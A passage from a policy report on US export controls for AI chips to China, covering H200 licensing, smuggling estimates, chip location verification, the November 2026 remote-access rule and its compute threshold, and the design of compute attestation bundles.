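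The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to these customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, or a third of the two countries' combined total.

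This ceiling is looser than it sounds. AMD's chips have a separate allowance, so two suppliers can each reach 50%. The count is cumulative, so an older product with years of American sales starts with a large allowance. The ceiling also limits China's share of H200s but not its share of compute, and American companies are moving from the H200 to Blackwell.

The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement to pass on models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application. Military users may not have remote access to the chips.

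A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and customs records can show how many chips crossed the border, but information about the users comes from the Chinese buyer, through an exporter that wants the sale to go ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not specify how to find out what the chips computed or who received the resulting model.

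### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing allowed in

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but sales began slowly. Nvidia shipped the first chips in the quarter ending 26 July, half a year after the rule, and they brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-center revenue, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the next quarter, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

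Before the halt, Beijing had held back imports for months to reduce dependence on American technology. AsiaOne also carried reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The reported 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters would amount to between 77,000 and 105,000 chips, which agrees with ten buyers receiving about 10,000 each. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth almost $19 billion, nearly six times the most Nvidia can have earned from these sales. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked the revenue, or the reported number is too high. Under a 50% ceiling, Nvidia would also need at least 1.2 million American sales before it could license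 that many chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would add about 60% to that total, if they exist and Beijing lets them in. The ten buyers' deliveries so far have added perhaps 10%.

### Did the controls reduce Chinese compute?

The best evidence that export controls have limited China's compute is the size of its share. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had recently supplied 20 to 25% of its data-center revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of all AI compute, they would have owned about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, four times what Epoch AI estimates they owned. The comparison is crude, because revenue doesn't measure compute directly and other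 suppliers have different customers, but only a very large error could explain a fourfold difference.

Smuggling adds only a little to China's share of the world's compute. Adding 300,000 diverted H100s to China's total would raise its share from about 5% to 6.5%. Nobody can count diverted chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, press reports and resellers' offers. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated between about 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

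Domestic production hasn't filled the gap either, because Huawei still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia. Export controls on finished chips are only part of the reason. Huawei is also short of advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, which other controls restrict. Without those separate controls, a ban on finished chips would mainly have created a protected market for Huawei.

Critics argue that this is happening anyway, but slowly. Chinese developers who cannot rely on American chips have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, and each adaptation makes the next one easier. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, and can spend the income on better products. China also continues to buy foreign manufacturing equipment. Faisal reports that the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. On this view, the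 United States could face a rival chip industry a decade from now that it can no longer influence.

Whether selling chips would prevent substitution depends on Beijing. Opponents of the controls expect Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips if they can get good ones. In 2026 Washington allowed such sales, but Beijing restricted them. This is evidence against the idea that the US can stop substitution by selling more, though Beijing might have been less determined without the previous three years of controls. It also complicates the case for the controls because, for the H200 at least, China's own policy was limiting Chinese compute by late 2026, and Beijing can change that policy whenever it wants.

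On this evidence, the controls very probably left Chinese companies with much less compute of their own than they would have bought without them. No one has shown how much this slowed Chinese AI, partly because these companies can rent chips abroad.

### Finding out where a chip is

A licence is worth little if the chips move after delivery, so several proposals would have each chip help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the answer back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

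maximum distance (km) = 300 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives the answer 10 milliseconds later. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The true distance is usually well below the maximum, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. Using several servers narrows the area further.

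A late answer shows much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so the method can rule out that a chip is in a banned country but can't prove that it is in one.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Hainan, but not from the data centers across the strait in Malaysia. The method also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip verified to be in Malaysia could still be training a model for a customer in Beijing.

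The check locates the secret key rather than the chip itself. If someone extracted the key from a chip and put it in another machine, that machine could answer from the permitted place while the chip worked elsewhere. According to Voltgrid News, well-resourced adversaries could also make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. A chip with no network connection can't answer, so a rule has to specify a consequence for not answering, such as an inspection within a few days. Otherwise, a smuggler can avoid the check by disconnecting the chip.

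### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is now part of the annual defense bill. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026, and the House had not yet voted on it when *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) was published. The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Under the January rule, officials already deny licenses for those chips by default, so the ban would mainly stop them from making exceptions.

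Timed signals are only one option in the Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, as Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Under that wording, chips that are already abroad and stay where they are would apparently escape the requirement. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of timed signals, and a signed statement from a company might also be enough, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that owners can prepare for inspections that follow a predictable schedule, so inspectors would need to come at random or at very short notice.

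The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the Act in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

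Nvidia's announcements since then support Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau. It does this using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers over 100,000 data-center chips. The company had supplied about 12 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so even if each covered chip were as fast as five H100s, the software would cover only about 4% of that total.

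Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to Voltgrid News. The H200, the chip Washington has licensed for China, belongs to the older Hopper generation.

Chinese buyers may also refuse chips that report their location. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. A location check that only signs a random number reveals little about the customer's work, but the buyer has to trust that the software does nothing else, which is hard to check when the supplier controls both the chip and the code.

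## Licensing compute rented from another country

A Chinese company that cannot get a license to buy an advanced AI chip may be able to rent one. It could, for example, open an account with a cloud company in Malaysia, upload its code and training data, and download the finished model to Shanghai. The chips never leave Malaysia, so a location check would find them where they should be. Until November 2026, US export controls did not generally stop data centers from offering this service.

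The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys chips from Nvidia. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), US authorities are also investigating whether it helped others evade the export controls, and Malaysia is investigating its local unit. Megaspeed denies the allegations. It was often legal to rent out chips from Malaysia even when smuggling the same chips into China was already illegal.

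### Why export law fits renting badly

Export law was written for goods that are shipped across borders. A licence for a shipment of chips can name the buyer, the address and the quantity, which usually stay the same for a while. But a bank may rent a chip in the morning and an AI developer may rent the same chip that evening, and either customer may be renting it out to someone else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau reasoned that an export meant sending hardware, software or code abroad, and that a customer who only used a remote machine received none of these.

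Since November 2023, sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China have needed a licence. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated this requirement. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needed a licence to own a rack of H100s, but could rent the same rack from a Singaporean company without one.

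### What the November rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the Bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The Bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

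The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order now requires it. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the H100, and the rule applies whether or not anyone uses the chip to build a superhuman system.

The main provision, section 744.24, controls the chips but does not require a licence for the rental service itself. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

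Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers with 2,000 H100s to a Japanese cloud company, which plans to rent half of them to an AI developer from Hangzhou. The manufacturer could previously treat this as a sale to a Japanese buyer. Now it has to ask who will rent the chips, and it needs a licence if it learns about the developer. It can't protect itself by not asking, because US export law treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

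As with chip sales, a Singaporean company with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese, while the Beijing office of a German company does not. The rule also covers indirect access, so the Hangzhou developer can't avoid it by renting through a reseller in Dubai. But it apparently wouldn't cover a start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent, even if all its engineers stayed in Beijing. Data centers and exporters have to investigate Chinese ownership and control, which should reveal some of these cases, but the licence requirement depends on the headquarters.

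A covered chip also stays covered when it is built into a server abroad. Many American export controls exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies can't use this exemption when they know about a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

Under the rule, officials will review applications to rent chips to Chinese companies case by case, whereas they normally refuse to license chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting chips in Singapore than of buying them there. The restrictions apply to overseas data centers, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so this rule alone would apparently not stop a Chinese company from renting there.

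### The threshold in chips and training time

Computing becomes "significant" above 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

To find out how long a customer would need to train a model at the threshold, one has to divide the TPP by the bit length, which gives trillions of operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, this is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

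At 40% of this peak speed the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

Training would take nearly as long on newer chips. Nvidia's published speed for the B200 is about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000. The threshold then equals about 333 chips instead of 758, but their total speed is the same, so training would also take 386 days. Some newer chips are especially fast with 4-bit numbers and get a higher TPP from that mode. Fewer of these would fit below the threshold, so a customer would take longer to train a model in 16-bit.

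Training with 8-bit numbers halves the time, if the chips still reach 40% of their peak:

| Training run | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (about DeepSeek-V3) | 116 days | 58 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A Chinese developer could thus train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size within a few months without exceeding the threshold, but training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at one site would take too long to be useful. The threshold is reasonable if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented compute, but it still allows a lot of serious work, including experiments and running finished models.

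The threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses the chips. Eight hundred H100s rented for a day exceed it, although they perform less than 3 × 10^22 operations. Seven hundred H100s rented for two years stay below it and perform 1.7 × 10^25. A limit on chip-hours would cover the two-year rental but not the one-day rental. Capacity is easier to administer, though, because an exporter can estimate it before shipping the chips and nobody has to keep a running total.

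Whether a data center exceeds the threshold may also depend on whether it adds its customers' capacity together. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same building, their combined capacity exceeds the threshold, though neither exceeds it alone. Morrison Foerster describes a total provided to "companies", which suggests adding the two, while Wiley's alert describes computing provided to "an entity". Until the Bureau says otherwise, a cautious operator would add them.

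### Linked data centers

A provider could try to stay below 12 million TPP by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. The rule therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each would count as 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP.

Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers, so many of them may have to count Chinese customers' chips across a whole region. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to comment on.

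Unrelated providers are harder to cover. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies and connect them itself. At 40% of peak, these would reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks, though slow connections between the sites would make the training take longer. It is debatable whether such sites count as linked, and each provider would see only one customer below the threshold with a lot of outside traffic. Banks face a similar problem when customers split deposits to avoid a reporting limit, and they deal with it partly by reporting suspicious patterns to an authority that can combine reports from different banks.

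### Chips that are already there

Section 744.24 covers later changes of use as well as new shipments, so that it reaches chips already installed abroad. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and a year later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. This applies even if the chips haven't moved, because American export law already counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. The licence is required even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase.

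Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much more to a provider that needs each new generation of American chips to stay competitive than to one that wants no more of them. Providers must have the licence by the deadline, so one that applies on time could still miss it if officials take too long.

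Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Providers can point to opinions from 2009 and 2014 in which the Bureau said that cloud computing fell outside its regulations. The Bureau could reply by citing the 2023 licence requirement. If a provider bought a whole cluster for one Chinese tenant, who then controlled it day and night, officials could argue that the tenant was the chips' real user and that the export had needed a licence. That argument is much weaker against a provider that rented spare capacity to many customers by the hour. Until the Bureau or a court settles the question, a provider that applies for a licence may draw attention to contracts it signed years ago.

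### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

The November rule makes data centers collect information that the US government can't easily collect itself. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar role for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that they could serve as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers by securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. Their main example was the since-revoked Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to propose reporting duties for American cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models.

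A provider knows who signed the contract and who pays the bill. It also knows which chips the customer used and for how long, since it charges for them. These records put an upper limit on the number of operations the customer performed. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If the customer used 16-bit numbers and reached 40% of peak speed, the actual total is about 10^24. The provider can therefore use the bill to rule out a run of 10^25 operations on those chips without inspecting the model.

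Network traffic gives clues about the kind of work rented chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips exchange updates with each other at regular intervals, and relatively little data enters or leaves the building. When a customer runs a finished model for the public, requests arrive and answers leave throughout the day. Heim, Fist and colleagues thought that providers could use such non-confidential information to estimate both the type of a workload and the amount of computing it took. Training and public use have since become harder to tell apart, because developers now often train models by having them generate many answers and learn from the results, which mixes the two patterns. A customer could also add misleading traffic to disguise its work.

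A cloud provider normally can't tell which model a customer is training, what data the customer is using or what the model will do. Many customers encrypt their data or rent whole machines on which the provider runs none of its own software. A provider could demand access, but few companies would then trust it with their most valuable secrets. If a customer splits a job among several clouds, each provider sees only its own part.

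Most of section 744.24 depends on things providers can see. To apply the threshold, a provider needs to know how many chips a customer can use and where the customer's ultimate parent is based, but not whether the customer is training a model. Most of the difficulty lies in tracing the parent, since counting the chips is easy. A reseller may refuse to name its own customers, and shell companies can hide who owns a business, so checking only the name on the contract isn't enough.

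These checks resemble the customer screening that the January rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese chip buyers to do. Data-center owners outside China are more likely to cooperate with American officials, but they also want to keep a paying customer.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 doesn't require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. The Bureau exempts them on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to recommend shoes, but would need a licence to train a language model on them.

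This exemption depends on what the customer runs on the chips, which the provider doesn't know. Modern recommenders are large neural networks that companies train on the same chips as language models, and a company can switch from one to the other by loading different code. It might also have good reasons to do both on one cluster. Traffic and working hours may reveal a clumsy violation, but being sure requires inspecting the code or obtaining some proof of what ran on the chips. Without that, the provider has to rely largely on the customer's word. This matters most for large internet companies, which often build both recommenders and language models.

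### Licences for five countries

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for the chips in its data center even if it has no Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

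Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. Google can thus equip a data center in Malaysia without the licence that a local competitor would need. It would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise, but it gives them a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

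The Bureau warns that it may impose import restrictions, tighten licensing and blacklist the companies involved if a country tolerates evasion. These penalties give governments a reason to monitor their own data centers, which the Bureau can't do from Washington.

The rule also covers chips that companies design themselves. A company that could neither buy nor rent enough Nvidia chips might otherwise design its own and have a foreign factory make them. Foreign chip factories and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a place where AI chips can't be sent without a licence.

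The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on exporting model parameters. The government never enforced these provisions, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it leaves the Bureau relying on control of the chips. If a Chinese customer trains a model abroad, the repealed control will not stop the customer from downloading it. The Bureau kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which it needs to control chips from Taiwan.

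### Reactions in Asia and the United States

Malaysia has accepted the rule but is struggling to apply it. AsiaOne reported that its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. He wanted more details on licensing and services for third parties, and said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies there also need clearer guidance. Malaysia has much at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021.

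Two weeks later, Johari said that the authorities lacked proper records of who was using chips in the country, so Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on help from host governments. American officials know who received licensed exports, and data centers know their tenants, but the Malaysian government had neither list, even though it has the power to enter the data centers.

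Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia will accept US conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere. He describes a condition that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States (*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). That differs from a licence for chips entering Malaysia, so his statement doesn't show how far the country will go in checking who rents those chips.

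Singapore's response was more cautious. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. They also said Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls, as AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported.

China objected on 17 November, the day after the announcement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to business between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions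 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since a Malaysian company and a Chinese customer may now need American permission for a contract that involves no one in the United States. The United States responds that the chips depend on American technology and that buyers accept the conditions attached to it.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had resigned days earlier after reports linking him personally to a businesswoman who had worked at Megaspeed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

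### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the main export control law so that the government could regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their shipment. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. At a Chinese foreign ministry briefing on 13 November, a Bloomberg reporter said that lawmakers and the Commerce Department were speeding up a bill to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power abroad (杨 and 朱, 2026, *美方正推动新法案阻止中国公司远程使用美国境外算力 外交部回应*). The reporter did not name the bill.

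The Act would still matter now that the November rule is in force. The Bureau can rewrite its own rule, and a later administration could withdraw it, as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule. A company could also challenge the Bureau for treating a new rental contract as a transfer of chips when the chips haven't moved. Explicit authority over remote access would make that challenge much harder. It could presumably also extend to chips in American data centers, which a rule about exports doesn't reach. The Act would not help a provider find out who owns its customer or what the customer's code does.

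## What a compute attestation bundle must contain

Licences, contracts and bills can show who has chips and for how long, but a verifier needs evidence from the machines to establish what the chips computed. A compute attestation bundle contains the evidence for one claim, for example that a company trained a model with less than 10^25 FLOP.

No agreed format for such a bundle appears to exist. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, reported problems including inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the lists of expected firmware for its network equipment follow a draft specification that may still change. A designer therefore has to work out the contents from the claim the bundle is meant to support.

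### Working backwards from the claim

To believe the company's claim about a model it trained on rented chips, the verifier has to know which chips the company used, where they were, for how long, who was renting them, what they were running and how the rule counts operations.

Each of these questions calls for a different kind of record:

| Part | What it shows | Whom the verifier must trust | What it discloses | What it leaves open |
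|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identities and certificates | Each chip is a genuine product of a known type | The chip maker | Number and types of chips | Whether the prover has other chips |
| Location evidence | Each chip's key was within a certain distance of a server | The chip maker and the server's operator | Rough location | Who is using the chip |
| Customer record | Who rented the chips | The data center and whoever checked the customer's ownership | A business relationship | Resellers and hidden owners |
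| Firmware and software measurements | Which code the machine started | The chip makers and whoever reviewed the code | Software versions | Flaws in the code |
| Fresh random challenge | The chip signed its report after receiving the challenge | Nobody else, if the verifier chose the number | Nothing | What happened at other times |
| Chip-hours | The most operations the chips can have performed | The data center | Size and length of the rental | How hard the chips worked |
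| Operation counters | How many operations the chips performed | The maker of the counter | How efficiently the prover trains | Which model the operations were for |
| Commitments to code, data and weights | The prover has not changed these files since | Nobody, if the hash function is sound | Nothing about their contents | Whether the chips used these files |
| The claim | The limit, the period, the model and the counting rule | Nobody | Whatever the prover chooses to state | Whether it is true |
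| Signatures | Who vouches for each record | The signers, to protect their keys | The signers' identities | Whether the signers are honest |

Here, a "measurement" is a hash of code or a configuration, not a reading of how much work a machine did. The weights are the model's parameters.

The records support the claim only in combination. A commitment to the training code does not show that anyone ran the code, and a software measurement shows that a machine started some program but not which data the program read. The bundle has to link the two records, for example by having the measured program hash the data as it trains and include the hash in a signed report.

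### From the key in the chip to the verifier's check

Cloud customers created the market for hardware attestation. A hospital analysing patient records on a rented machine doesn't want the cloud company's staff to read them. It can use a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment (TEE) in which the processor encrypts the memory so that the cloud company's system software cannot read it. Nvidia's confidential computing extends this protection to the AI chip. Before sending any records, the hospital uses attestation to check that the protection is in place.

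Nvidia has published few details of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its software. The check works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, by mixing its secret with measurements of that firmware. The chip signs a certificate for the new key with the original one.
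3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, leading from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The verifier sends a new random number, as in a location check, and the chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the report includes the random number. It also has room for 64 measurements of the firmware and configuration.
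5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

The central processor (CPU) produces a similar report about the virtual machine. In Intel's version, TDX, the report contains a hash of the software image the machine started and a field that the software inside can fill in, for example with hashes of a model or dataset. According to Intel, trust in the AI chip depends on the CPU's protected environment, so the inspector has to check both.

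NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result of a successful check, including the chip's model and unique identifier, whether it started securely, whether its debugging functions are off and whether its measurements match. No field records the number of operations, the chip's location or the program it ran, so those parts of the bundle have to come from elsewhere.

Each check also depends on Nvidia, which makes the chip, issues the certificates, publishes the expected values and runs the revocation service. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes another service that does the whole comparison and returns a signed verdict. A verifier can do the comparison itself, but Intel notes that the local version still gets the expected values and certificate status from Nvidia. Most hospitals can accept this dependence, but a Chinese inspector checking an American data center would be relying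 on an American company subject to American law.

A report also describes only one moment. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software checks chips daily or on demand. For a training run that lasts weeks, the verifier should ask for reports at the start, at the end and at times the prover can't predict.

### Thousands of chips at once

Confidential computing began with single chips, which limited its use for large training runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor its direct links to other chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

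In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on a server of eight B200 chips with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed training by 10 to 13%, and running finished models by about 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings. Arithmetic within each chip was almost unaffected. The training slowdown came from encrypting the data that the chips constantly send each other. It would add about five days to a 38-day run, which is significant but not prohibitive.

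Large runs use hundreds of such servers, but Asad and Grunseid did not test the connections between them. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips. Nertney and Gilson also describe a method for several machines, but warn that the verifier must confirm that all the parts belong to one system. Otherwise, an operator could forward a challenge to a compliant chip elsewhere and present its answer as coming from the chip doing the training.

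Confidential mode also makes operations harder to count. Nvidia turns off detailed profiling in this mode so that the measurements can't leak a customer's secrets. A prover therefore can't simply run the usual performance tools in confidential mode and add their readings to the bundle.

### Laminator

The closest existing thing to a compute attestation bundle comes from research on model cards, in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. Readers normally have to trust these descriptions. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that backs them with attestations.

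Laminator runs a short program called a measurer inside a protected area of an Intel CPU. To attest to training, the measurer hashes the training data, model design and settings as it reads them, trains the model and hashes the result. The processor then signs a statement containing these hashes. Other measurers attest to a dataset's make-up, a model's test accuracy or which model produced a given answer.

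Duddu and colleagues use the term "assertion bundle" for these attestations together with certificates from outside organisations. An outside certificate might confirm that a hash belongs to a well-known public dataset. The verifier has a list of approved measurers and the statements each may make, so a program approved for measuring accuracy can't certify the training data.

Matching hashes link the statements. If the model hash in the training statement also appears in the accuracy statement, both concern the same model. The verifier can follow these links from dataset to finished model without seeing either.

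Laminator adds very little time to long computations. Training the largest language model in the tests, with two million parameters, took 59 hours on a CPU, and Laminator added about an eighth of a second. The highest overhead for training was 0.32%, on a run of 11 seconds. For single answers, the overhead ranged from 39% to almost 4,000%, because producing a hardware signature took longer than most of the models took to answer. Attesting to an ordinary signing key once and then using it for every answer reduced the range to between 17% and 117%. None of these figures include the overhead of running in a protected environment.

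### PAL\*M

Laminator keeps the whole computation inside the CPU, which is far too slow for a large language model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a confidential virtual machine with an H100. It also has to handle datasets too large for protected memory, which stay on an ordinary disk where the machine's owner could replace them after the program hashes them but before it trains on them.

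PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. Training usually takes records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the sequence would come out differently every time. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × …

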